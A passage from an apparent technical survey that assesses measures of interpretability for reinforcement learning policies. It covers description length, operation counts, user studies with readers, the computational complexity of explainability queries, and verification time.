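K_L and K_M are the policy's shortest lengths in the two languages, and c depends on the languages but not on the policy. c is negligible for very complex policies but can determine the result for small ones, because an interpreter may take thousands of bits, while policy A needs about 16 by Halstead's count.

A policy's length can depend heavily on the language it is written in. A language could have a single instruction that takes nine numbers, computes three weighted sums and chooses the action with the largest sum. Policy B already has this form, and Policy A can be rewritten in it with a "left" score of −velocity, a "right" score of velocity and a constant "nothing" score of −1, as long as ties go to "right". If every number takes the same space, A and B have the same length in this language, even though B's Halstead volume is about ten times A's.

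Halstead volume is a rough description length, but it omits the bits needed to define the vocabulary. It includes the bits needed to choose 30.830 from the list of symbols, but not those needed to specify the number itself. Storing a number between about −33 and 33 to three decimal places takes 16 bits, so B's nine constants alone need 144 bits.

Using the shortest description as a measure of interpretability has two further problems. First, no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice researchers have to fix a language and measure the program they have. Kohler and colleagues do this by rewriting all their policies as the same kind of plain code before counting bytes. The second, more basic problem is that the shortest length depends only on the policy's behaviour, so policy B and the oblique tree that reproduces it must have the same value. The measure therefore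 cannot be used to judge whether people would find the tree or the formulas easier to read, which is usually the question.

### Policies written by coding agents

The choice of what to count can change which policies look simplest. In a comparison from November 2026, for example, Chirra and colleagues asked coding agents (language models with tools for writing, running and revising code) to write policies for three cooperative games: Yokai, the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. These are the average counts for seven models across 11 versions of the games.

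| Model | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume (bits) | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 159.7 | 34,678 | 316.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 134.5 | 31,329 | 181.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118.4 | 36,866 | 264.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2 | 30,951 | 201.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 20,914 | 297.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.4 | 9,580 | 184.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.2 | 9,548 | 132.6 |

GPT-6 Astra's policies have the second most branching but are the second shortest. They have about 40% more branching than Claude Opus 5's policies and about 40% fewer lines, and both differences are well outside the margins of error. Across all seven models, Kendall's τ is 0.81 between cyclomatic complexity and Halstead volume, but only 0.43 between either of them and the number of lines.

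Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different texts. Chirra and colleagues counted lines in the source code, but computed the other two measures on a lower-level version that the JAX programming library produces from it. This version avoids some of the problems above because it breaks many library calls into basic operations and leaves out code that has no effect, but it is not the version a person would read.

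They also changed the definition of cyclomatic complexity to include operations that select between two values without branching. This makes a big difference for code in this style. For example, one statement in one of Astra's cooking policies contains four nested selections that determine which way to walk, but it has no branches under the usual definition.

Chirra and colleagues used the counts to describe how complex the policies were and did not test whether people could read them. Their results therefore cannot show whether Astra's short, dense policies are easier to understand than Opus's longer ones.

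### Experiments with readers

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Lage and colleagues, whose sets of if-then rules resemble small policies. They recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, which tested three kinds of complexity in two settings. They analysed only the 367 of these 900 people who did well enough on practice questions, so the results describe readers who could already do the task.

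The rule sets had 2 to 10 lines and 1 to 5 newly defined concepts. Each new concept slowed readers about six times as much as an extra line, so a measure that counts a definition as just another line would badly underestimate how much it slows them. Each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about two seconds. Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no clear effect.

The evidence on length is also weaker than the evidence on concepts. After correcting for the number of tests, Lage and colleagues found a clear effect of length on response time in only one of the two settings. They name the recipe setting in the text, but their table of results indicates the medical one. Length had no clear effect on accuracy, but this may not hold for policies much longer than ten lines.

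People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept stayed embedded in the rules than when it had its own name and definition. If this carried over to policies, B might be quicker to use without its three named scores, as its lower Halstead volume would suggest. But it may not, because Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment on logic programs in which recognizable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. A familiar name such as "velocity" probably helps more than a new term the reader has to look up.

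The form of a model can matter separately from its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared ways of presenting models that assess credit applications. According to the summary by Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the alternatives. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the result for each, so it can be much larger than a tree that makes the same decisions. With three yes-or-no conditions, a full table has eight entries, while a tree that stops as soon as the result is settled might have four leaves. But Lage and colleagues also mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

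*Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) notes that most learning algorithms measure complexity instead of comprehensibility, for example by counting leaves, conditions in rules or connections in a network. It concludes from earlier user studies that such measures are too simple on their own. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

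Software engineers have tested more measures, on code that people use in practice. Scalabrino and colleagues asked 63 people to try to understand up to eight Java methods each, from a set of 50. Thirteen of the participants were professional developers, and most of the others were undergraduates. They could search the web while reading. Anyone who claimed to understand a method then answered three questions about it, on the meaning of a name and the purposes of a call to other code in the project and of an external component.

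The researchers compared the 444 resulting evaluations with the 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the developer. After they removed near-duplicates, 73 measures remained. Of these, 51 had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1 with every indicator of understanding, and the strongest correlations were only about 0.16. Java experience correlated with correct answers at 0.13, about as strongly as the better measures of the code.

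This failure doesn't show that size is irrelevant to a policy's interpretability. The questions depended heavily on knowing names and libraries, whereas someone computing a policy's action mainly has to follow its logic. The researchers also correlated the measures with individual evaluations rather than each method's average. Results varied slightly more between people on the same method than between methods for the same person, so even a perfect measure of each method's average difficulty would have had a limited correlation with them.

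Other researchers reanalysed an earlier version of the data and found that combinations of measures could partly separate methods that people understood from those they did not. Scalabrino and colleagues then tried combinations on their larger dataset. The predictions improved but remained too inaccurate for practical use, even though the test was fairly generous. It left out one evaluation at a time, so the models could learn from other people's results on the same method.

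A later study by Lavazza and colleagues found more support for size. It timed three master's students with similar experience as they correctly fixed faults in 32 Java methods. The fixes were trivial, so nearly all of the time went into understanding the code. Models based on only one or two measures predicted these times with an average error of about 30%. Cognitive Complexity did not substantially improve on older measures. Three similar students cannot represent readers in general, but using them removed much of the variation between people that obscured the earlier results.

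The two studies are easier to reconcile if size affects how long people take more than whether they succeed. The experiments with if-then rules also suggest this, as does *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*. According to *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), that study found that Cognitive Complexity tracked reading time and people's ratings better than it tracked correct answers. Policy size is therefore a reasonable rough guide to how long someone will need to work through a policy of a given class, but weak evidence that they will get the action right or notice a fault.

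The same review describes a brain-imaging study in which difficult algorithms required more mental effort even though their code was simple and scored low on the standard measures. Policy A likewise scores close to the minimum on almost every measure, although nothing in its text explains why it works.

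## The work of computing one action

A reader can work out what a policy does in one state without reading most of its text. In a decision tree, they answer one test after another from the root to a leaf and skip the other branches. Lipton's definition of simulatability covers both the work of computing one action and the size of the whole model.

Pruning a tree can reduce its size much more than the work of computing one action. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* reports cutting a tree for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, from 1,024 leaves to 32. The average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The pruned tree has 97% fewer leaves, but if both trees were balanced, the number of tests needed for one action only halved, from ten to five.

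### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues proposed the runtime operation count, the number of arithmetic and logical steps a model executes on a given input. They meant it as a stand-in for the work a person does when running the model in their head or with a calculator. They measured it by rewriting the prediction code of the Python library scikit-learn in pure Python and recording every operation as the code ran.

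Their example is a decision tree with two inputs, *a* and *b*. When *a* is −80 and *b* is 200, the answer is at depth 5 and takes 17 operations. When *a* is −64 and *b* is 115, the answer is at depth 10 and takes 32. At each test, the code performs three operations:

- it reads a value from memory, which counts as arithmetic
- it checks whether it has reached a leaf
- it makes the comparison that decides which branch to take

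Two operations remain, one arithmetic and one logical. These are presumably a last read from memory and the check that finds the leaf. The count for a tree is therefore:

- operations = 3 × depth + 2

This gives 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations at depth 5 (6 arithmetic and 11 logical) and 3 × 10 + 2 = 32 at depth 10 (11 arithmetic and 21 logical).

By this formula, policy A takes five operations. Someone reading "if velocity is below 0, push left; otherwise push right" makes only one comparison, and the other four operations are the library's bookkeeping. This bookkeeping grows with depth, so it does no harm when comparing trees, but it can distort a comparison between a tree and a policy written as a formula. The next table therefore counts only the multiplications, additions and comparisons in the policy itself.

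| Policy | Multiplications | Additions and subtractions | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| B as an oblique tree | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| MountainCar network | 1,344 | 1,344 | 74 | 2,762 |

Computing each of B's three scores takes two multiplications and two additions or subtractions, and finding the largest score takes two comparisons. The oblique tree first compares "left" with "right", then compares the winner with "nothing". Every state therefore passes through two of the tree's three tests, and each test takes two multiplications, one addition or subtraction and one comparison.

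B and its oblique tree are almost the same size, at 37 and 34 symbols, and choose the same action in every state, but the tree needs little more than half as many operations. The two policies have the same description length in its ideal form. Their operation counts differ because the count depends on how a policy is written as well as what it does.

A low count means that individual actions are easy to work out, but the count doesn't measure how much there is to learn. For example, the MountainCar policy written as a table of 10,000 cells would score about as well as policy A, although nobody could take in the whole table.

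### Averaging over states

The work a tree does to compute an action can vary from state to state, unlike that of a linear map or a simple network, so a single number for a tree has to be an average or a maximum. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) uses the average decision path length, which is the average number of tests a tree applies per example in a reference dataset. It uses this instead of the number of nodes because a node count might penalize an accurate tree that has short paths for most examples and longer ones for a few outliers.

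The choice of reference states matters a lot for a policy, because the policy influences which states the agent meets. Suppose a tree uses two tests in 99% of the states the agent visits and twelve in the other 1%, so its average path is 2.1 tests. An engineer investigating a crash may well find that it happened in the 1%, and would then have to follow all twelve tests.

Pruning can greatly reduce a tree's leaf count while barely changing its average path length. One of the methods in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* counts how often the running policy visits each node and tries to remove the nodes with the fewest visits. Deleting a test that only 1% of states reach shortens the average path by just 0.01 tests.

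Researchers still use path length as evidence of interpretability without testing readers. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes NEXUS, a system in which a few readable rules choose a skill, such as surfacing for air, and a neural network carries it out. On the Atari game Seaquest, the rules need 2.5 to 3 checks per decision, compared with 23.56 for NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the actions directly. The paper notes that three or four conditions fit easily within human working memory.

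But NUDGE's 23.56 checks produce an action, while NEXUS's three only determine which skill to use. The paper states that its figures leave out the neural skills. A reader can follow why the NEXUS agent switched to a skill but cannot work out its next move without running a network, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system's actions are easier to simulate. Counting the network's operations too could easily reverse the ranking.

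The executed path can also contain more tests than are needed to determine the action. Suppose a tree first tests whether the car is left of −0.5, and then on both branches tests whether its velocity is below 0, with the same actions as policy A. Every decision takes two tests, but velocity alone determines the action. A reader who follows every step will get the right action but may wrongly conclude that position matters. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found that such unnecessary tests are common in trees trained on public datasets.

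### An experiment with 1,000 people

Slack and colleagues also tested their count on people, which few researchers who propose such measures have done. They recruited 1,000 participants online, paid each $3.50, and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried. The models were yes-or-no classifiers, not policies, but the participants' task was much like computing an action.

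Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three units per hidden layer, in random order. Much like one of B's scores, logistic regression computes a weighted sum and outputs yes if the result is high enough. The researchers trained the models on four artificial datasets with two, three or five inputs. They named the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and so on, so that nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. They had also planned a dataset with ten inputs but dropped it after pilot studies showed how long people took.

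Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other models, they used a worksheet to multiply each input by a number, write down the results and add them up, with a new page for each layer of the network. After giving the model's output for one set of inputs, they had to say what the output would be if one of the values changed. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

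| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

These percentages overstate how well readers followed the models, since guessing would get half of the single questions right. If everyone who failed to follow the model had guessed at random, only about 54% would have worked out the tree's answer on the original input, 27% the regression's and 20% the network's. These rates are low for models with at most five inputs, especially for logistic regression, which people commonly call interpretable.

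The researchers concluded that people could predict the effect of a changed input for trees and regressions but not for networks. The 54% for networks was not significantly better than guessing after they corrected for running 28 statistical tests, but it would have passed the usual threshold without the correction. It is therefore safer to say that people did very badly than that they could not do the task at all.

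Time rose with the operation count on every task, most clearly on the original input. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. The researchers note this is not very surprising, because the worksheets made people do the operations one by one. Participants were much faster on the changed input, which suggests they used their earlier work to judge the effect of the change.

The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the number of operations rose, because everyone makes a mistake eventually. A person with a 1% chance of an error at each operation gets through 17 operations without one 84% of the time, 32 operations 72% of the time and 100 operations only 37% of the time.

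For trees, accuracy fell clearly as the count rose, but for regressions and networks there was no clear trend. The count may not predict accuracy for these models, but the experiment was a weak test of this because it included few different counts for them. The count for a regression or a network is the same for every input, so four datasets could provide at most four values for each type of model. A tree's count depends on which path the input takes, so the trees provided many different values. Some participants may also not have understood the worksheets, which would hide any effect of the count.

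The comparison between model types also doesn't show whether more operations make a model harder for people to follow. Every network took more operations than any regression, so people might have done worse on networks because of the extra operations, or because they lost track of which number belonged in which layer. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need models of different types with similar operation counts. The researchers found that people consistently failed on the largest networks, and suggested that the difficulty might begin at around 100 operations, but they had no tree or regression of that size to compare.

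They give the size of the display as the reason. A tree needs a path of 33 tests to reach 101 operations, and a full tree of that depth would have billions of leaves. But a chain in which every test leads either to an answer or to the next test would need only 33 tests in total and fit on a page or two. If people failed on the chain as often as on the network, that would be good evidence for the count. I expect them to do far better on the chain.

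So the positive result for accuracy comes only from trees, where the count is three times the depth plus two. This supports the claim that people make more mistakes on longer paths, but it doesn't justify treating a multiplication and a comparison as equal work, because ordinary trees contain no multiplications.

### Paths and whole trees

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied path length more carefully by varying it separately from tree size. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. For each question, the researchers recorded the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer it. Sixty-nine people, mostly students and researchers in computing, classified animals with the trees, and 52 of them went on to harder tasks.

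Increasing the depth by one step, with the number of leaves and branches per test held fixed, significantly slowed classification in 13 of 18 comparisons. People also rated the deeper questions as harder in 16 of 18. Extra leaves slowed people down too, but less consistently, and hardly at all when the answer was near the top of the tree.

Accuracy did not change, and people classified 97.6% of the animals correctly. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study were right only 77% of the time on trees. They were members of the public, and their trees were larger and had meaningless input names, so the difference could have several causes. An operation count would capture only the length of the path.

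The results changed when Piltaver and colleagues asked 52 people to rate how comprehensible each of 11 trees was as a whole. The number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree and 0.74 for the sum of the depths of all its leaves. Question depth also had a smaller advantage over leaf count when people had to find an unusual fact about a class of animals, because they had to search more of the tree.

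This is good evidence for treating Lipton's two senses of simulatability separately. Path length better predicts how long one answer will take, while the number of leaves better predicts how hard people think the whole tree is. However, the ratings are opinions about only 11 small trees, and the researchers warn against applying the results to much larger ones.

### Unfolding policies into plain code

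Kohler and colleagues measured both senses for reinforcement learning policies, using seconds for the work and bytes for the size. They distilled trained neural networks into about 40,000 small policies, including linear maps, trees and much smaller networks. They then "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as plain step-by-step Python, and measured how long it took to choose an action and how large its code was. They compared these measures with the difficulty of formally verifying the policies, and looked at how interpretability trades off against reward.

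Policy B is already unfolded, with every multiplication written out. In folded form, it would be a grid of six weights, a list of three constants and a call to a library function that multiplies the grid by the state. That call would look the same for a policy with thousands of constants.

The measured run time of a folded policy barely changes with the number of parameters, because a library call takes a fixed amount of time to set up and can then do many multiplications at once. Suppose a call takes 5 microseconds to set up and each multiplication adds 0.001 microseconds. If a single call did all the multiplications, B's six would take 5.006 microseconds and the MountainCar network's 1,344 would take about 6.3. The network does 224 times as many multiplications but takes only 27% longer. Code size also barely changes with the number of parameters when the weights are in a separate file.

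Unfolding makes every step of the policy add to its running time. In plain Python, each multiplication or comparison has roughly the same overhead, so the running time is roughly proportional to the number of operations. The experiment by Slack and colleagues is therefore the most relevant human evidence for the time measure, even though it used classifiers.

On unfolded code, trees are faster than neural networks but can be larger. For example, a balanced tree for MountainCar with 64 leaves makes six comparisons to choose an action, while a network with two hidden layers of four units each performs 82 operations. But the tree's code has to contain all 63 tests and 64 actions, while the network's code contains only 47 weights and constants. Written out in Python, the tree is roughly three times as long. A tree can be much larger and still be faster because it runs only a small part of its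 code for each action, while a network runs all of it.

Unfolding makes programs that use loops much longer. A rule such as "for each of the 20 enemies, if it is close, move away" is short and easy to understand. Unfolding turns it into 20 nearly identical checks, which take about the same time to run but many more bytes to store. Since a person would read the original loop, it would be sensible to report the size of programmatic policies both before and after unfolding.

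### The claim of agreement with user studies

Kohler and colleagues say that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, mainly that trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They recruited no participants and instead compared their results with earlier publications, which are about classifiers.

At least two of the cited works don't appear to have tested how well users understood the models. Freitas, Wieser and Apweiler (2010) describe *On the Importance of Comprehensible Classification Models for Protein Function Prediction* as a review paper. They argue that biologists can learn more from trees and rules than from black-box models, but that trees and rule sets stop being interpretable when they get too large. Kohler and colleagues also cite a 2011 paper by Martens and others, which, according to Piltaver and colleagues, measured the complexity of models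 instead of surveying users. If so, the agreement is partly between two computed measures.

Later work has repeated the claim more strongly. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* says that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, and cites Lipton's essay and a 2014 paper by Freitas. The title of Freitas's paper describes it as a position paper, and Piltaver and colleagues say it relies on expert judgement. Lipton's essay makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

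The conclusion is probably right for small trees. Slack and colleagues found that tree classifiers had a clear advantage over network classifiers, and *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network.

Even so, getting this one comparison right is weak support for a measure, since one that ranked trees and networks at random would agree with the user studies half the time. The agreement is also less consistent for size in bytes than for Kohler and colleagues' other measure, time, because size can favour the network. It provides no evidence about the finer comparisons that researchers want to make, such as whether a 16-leaf tree is easier to follow than a linear map. Testing those would require people to read the policies. The researchers could choose a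 few dozen of the 40,000 available policies on which time and size disagree and test which measure better predicts human performance.

### Seconds on a processor and human effort

Running time can be measured for any policy that runs, and unlike counting operations by hand, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether reading a value from memory counts as an operation. But it depends on the machine, the version of Python and whatever else the computer is doing, so times from different papers are hard to compare. An operation count is the same on every machine once researchers agree on what to count.

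Both measures rely on the assumption that a computation that takes little work for a computer also takes little work for a person. The staircase from the previous section is a good way to check this. It replaced a single oblique test with 15 ordinary tests, but each state passes through only four of them, three to find the band of position and one to check the velocity. The oblique test also takes four operations: two multiplications, an addition or subtraction, and a comparison. The two therefore have the same operation count and should have similar running times.

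Comparisons, additions and multiplications take different amounts of time for someone working with a pencil. As a rough guess, a comparison takes 2 seconds, an addition 10 and a multiplication 20. The staircase then takes 8 seconds and the oblique test 52. With these weights, policy A takes 2 seconds, policy B takes 184 and B's oblique tree takes 104. A calculator would narrow the gaps, so the right weights depend on the reader's tools. Researchers would have to estimate them by timing people rather than processors.

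A single operation can also vary in difficulty for a person. Multiplying by 30.830 is harder than multiplying by 2, though a computer takes about the same time for both. A cosine is one quick function call in Python, but most people cannot compute it without a calculator.

People can also take shortcuts that a program doesn't. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, a reader can see that B's "nothing" score is negative, because the constant is −0.630, the position adds only about 0.1, and the velocity lowers the score further. If they can also see that another score is positive, they can rule out "nothing" without finishing the calculation. An experienced reader might learn many such shortcuts, so the operation count is closer to the work of a beginner who follows every instruction.

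### One step or a whole episode

Kohler and colleagues distinguish the time a policy takes for one step from the time it takes for a whole episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single run of MountainCar. The choice between these measures can change which policy looks more interpretable.

In MountainCar, a good policy reaches the flag in about 100 steps, so following B through a whole run takes about 1,400 operations. A policy that never reaches the flag runs for the full 200 steps, so it takes twice as many operations if each step requires the same number. Episode time is therefore lower for policies that finish quickly. This is reasonable if the reader wants to check a complete run by hand, since a shorter run has fewer actions to check.

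In other tasks, episode time favours policies that fail early. CartPole gives the agent one point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, up to 500. A policy that drops the pole after ten steps has one-fiftieth of the episode time of an equally complex policy that succeeds, but it is not fifty times easier to understand. Episode times are comparable only between policies that run for similar numbers of steps, or after dividing by the number of steps, which gives the time per step again.

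Adding up the steps is also a poor model of how people follow an episode. A reader of policy A can see that the car will push left until it stops moving left, then push right until it stops moving right, and can describe the whole run in a sentence without making 100 separate comparisons. To know how many swings the run takes, they would have to calculate the car's motion, and neither time measure includes that calculation because the motion is part of the environment.

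## The difficulty of answering questions about a policy

People often want to know more about a policy than its next action, such as what would have made a robot brake or which of its sensor readings mattered. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed ranking classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They call a precise question about a model's output on a given input an explainability query. They consider one class more interpretable than another for a particular query if answering it has lower computational complexity for models in the first class.

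Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give one of two outputs, so a policy with two actions fits directly.

### Three queries on a small tree

Suppose a delivery robot checks whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether it is moving fast and whether the floor is wet. Its policy is a decision tree with five tests and six leaves:

- If there is an obstacle, brake when moving fast. When moving slowly, brake on a wet floor and drive on if it is dry.
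- If there is no obstacle, drive on when moving slowly. When moving fast, brake on a wet floor and drive on if it is dry.

In other words, the robot brakes when at least two of the three conditions are true. For example, it brakes when it is moving slowly towards an obstacle on a wet floor.

*Minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter the action. Here it is one, because the robot would drive on if either the obstacle were gone or the floor were dry. If the robot were also moving fast, two inputs would have to change.

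*Minimum sufficient reason* is the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the action, whatever the other inputs are. The obstacle and the wet floor are enough together, but neither is enough alone. The robot brakes at any speed when both are present, so the tree's test of speed is unnecessary here.

*Count completions* fixes some inputs and counts the ways of filling in the rest that lead to a given action. With an obstacle ahead and the other two inputs left open, the robot brakes in three of the four completions. That is a 75% chance of braking if the open inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no.

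### The ranking of trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues placed each query in a complexity class, which is a group of problems of similar difficulty. Their results use five of these:

- **P** contains problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. Trying every subset of 30 inputs means about a billion attempts, and 60 inputs means a billion times as many.
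- **coNP** is the mirror image of NP, with problems for which a computer can quickly check a counterexample.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** contains problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step.
- **#P** contains problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem instead of finding one.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. The ranking depends on the standard assumption that these classes differ, with P the easiest and #P the hardest.

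The table gives the results for three kinds of model. A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches can rejoin. The diagrams here never test the same input twice on a path. A perceptron is a linear model that outputs yes when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The extra query in the third row is whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
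|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams do better than networks on every query, and perceptrons do better than networks on every query except counting. This fits the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. But neither of the two is better overall, because perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on minimum sufficient reasons but worse on counting.

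A smallest sufficient reason is easier to find in a perceptron than in a decision tree. The robot's policy can be written as a perceptron that gives one point for each true condition and brakes at two points. A computer can rank a perceptron's inputs by how strongly they push towards the current output, then fix the top few and check whether the output stays the same under the worst values of the rest. A tree has no such ranking, because an input can matter on one branch and be absent from another. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

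Counting is easy in a tree because every state reaches exactly one leaf. With an obstacle ahead, the leaf for moving fast covers two completions and the leaf for moving slowly on a wet floor covers one, which add up to the three found above. Counting in a perceptron with many different weights requires finding how many combinations of weights reach a threshold, and no similar shortcut is known.

### What the class leaves out about one policy

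These results describe how the time needed to answer queries grows with model size for the hardest models in a class. The robot's policy has only eight states, so anyone can answer all the queries by listing the states, even if a network represents the policy.

Questions about large decision trees can also be much easier to answer than in the worst case. Finding even one smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-hard. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, trained trees on 90 datasets without a depth limit, and the trees for one dataset averaged more than 13,800 nodes. They searched for all the smallest sufficient reasons behind individual decisions, up to a limit of 10,000. Among the searches that finished, the median time exceeded one second for only two datasets.

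The result for counting in linear models is similarly pessimistic, but Barceló and colleagues show that counting is quick when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can always approximate the count efficiently. Neither shortcut works for networks in general. Suppose a linear policy has 180 yes-or-no inputs and weights that average 10, written to three decimal places. Multiplying the weights by 1,000 turns them into whole numbers that add up to about 1.8 million. The standard method then takes roughly 180 × 1.8 million, or 324 million, additions, which a computer can do in seconds.

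Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks, using a finer theory that measures how difficulty depends on a chosen feature of the problem. They proved that the minimum-change question is harder to answer for deeper networks, given a further assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the number of digits in each weight. But the smallest gap in depth their proof covers is between 6 layers and 36. The MountainCar network has only two hidden layers, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between it and a network with three.

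### Realistic inputs

The original queries cover every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur. Suppose the delivery robot always slows down on wet floors, so it never moves fast on one. When it moves slowly on a wet floor with no obstacle, it drives on. The smallest sufficient reason for that decision over all eight states has two inputs, the absence of an obstacle and the low speed. Over the six states that can occur, the absence of an obstacle is sufficient by itself.

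*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies how the difficulty changes when a second model, a detector, decides which inputs are realistic. If the detector is a neural network, all three main queries become as hard to answer for trees and linear models as for networks. If a tree is paired with a tree detector, the queries stay as easy as before. But if a linear model is paired with a linear detector, the minimum change query, which was in P for both trees and linear models, becomes NP-complete.

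Restricting questions to the states an agent can reach matters even more for policies than restricting them to realistic inputs does for classifiers, because an agent usually visits only a small part of its state space. Which states it can reach depends on the environment as well as the policy, and a simple tree may not be able to describe them. If identifying those states requires a neural network, then in the worst case questions about a readable policy are no easier to answer than questions about a neural network policy.

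### Voting models and rule lists

An ensemble combines several models by letting them vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between trees and linear models is much larger for ensembles than in the original ranking. Two linear models are enough to make minimum change NP-complete and checking a sufficient reason coNP-complete, and five make minimum sufficient reason Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

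For a fixed number of trees, every query studied can be answered in polynomial time except minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. The number of steps grows roughly as *m*^*k* for *k* trees with *m* leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves, which is manageable, but ten such trees have 10²⁰, too many to enumerate.

The result for two linear models is also relevant to single linear policies with three actions, such as policy B. Finding the smallest input change that changes the policy's action is easy, because only one other score has to exceed the current action's score. Finding the smallest change that leads to a particular action is harder, because that action's score has to exceed both of the others. With yes-or-no inputs, this can be as hard as choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact target, which is a standard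 NP-complete problem. A tree avoids this difficulty because a computer can check each leaf for the desired action and find the one that needs the fewest changes.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines when hard queries become manageable because some part of the problem is small. For a single tree, finding a minimum sufficient reason is manageable if the reason is short. With 180 inputs, there are about 956,000 sets of three to check, but more than 10¹⁵ sets of ten. This query is also manageable if one of the two outputs has few leaves. A large tree that brakes at only three leaves would therefore be easy to query, which could be useful for policies with a rare emergency action.

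The same analysis separates trees from lists and sets of if-then rules, although people often group them together as readable models. In a tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary inputs, even if it isn't the smallest one. With rules, this is hard, and so is finding the minimum change to the input that would change the output. One cause is that several rules can lead to the same output, so a change that disables one rule may leave another that still applies.

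### Verification time for policies

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a policy has some property in every relevant state, or finding a state where it doesn't. Researchers can measure how long this takes for a particular policy, so they don't have to judge that policy by the worst member of its class.

Kohler and colleagues trace the use of verification time as a measure of interpretability to Bastani and colleagues. But Bastani and colleagues claim only that trees are easier to verify, and they describe interpretability as the focus of other work.

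Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could move from a given state without changing the action, a numerical version of minimum change. Computing this distance for their 769-node tree, which plays the Atari game Pong, took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. For a neural network, it took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The network's answers were also less precise, to within 0.1 compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

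However, the researchers used different methods for the tree and the network. For the tree, they solved a small optimization problem for each leaf with a different action. For the network, they repeatedly ran Reluplex, a verification tool built for networks. Comparing two trees is fairer because the method is the same. A 7,967-node tree trained with DAgger had about ten times as many nodes as the smaller tree and took about 13 times as long, at 36 to 40 seconds per state. In this case, verification time adds little information beyond the node count.

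Kohler and colleagues ran a larger test on some of their distilled policies. They generated 500 random queries for each environment, each pairing a range of states with a range of actions. The solver checked whether the policy would choose any of those actions anywhere in that range of states. In LunarLander, for example, a useful query is whether the policy ever pushes the spacecraft towards the ground when it is already close to it. They reported times only for queries where the answer was no, because that answer rules out a danger.

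The researchers verified only neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. Verification took longer for networks with longer running times and larger code after unfolding, a relationship they describe as exponential. They say this validates their two measures and supports the theory of Barceló and colleagues.

The validation is weak because all three quantities increase with the size of the network. A count of weights would probably have shown the same pattern. Random queries may also be unlike the ones a safety engineer would ask, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem. Keeping only the "no" answers can mean that different networks are timed on different queries, since the answer to a query may be "no" for one network and "yes" for another.

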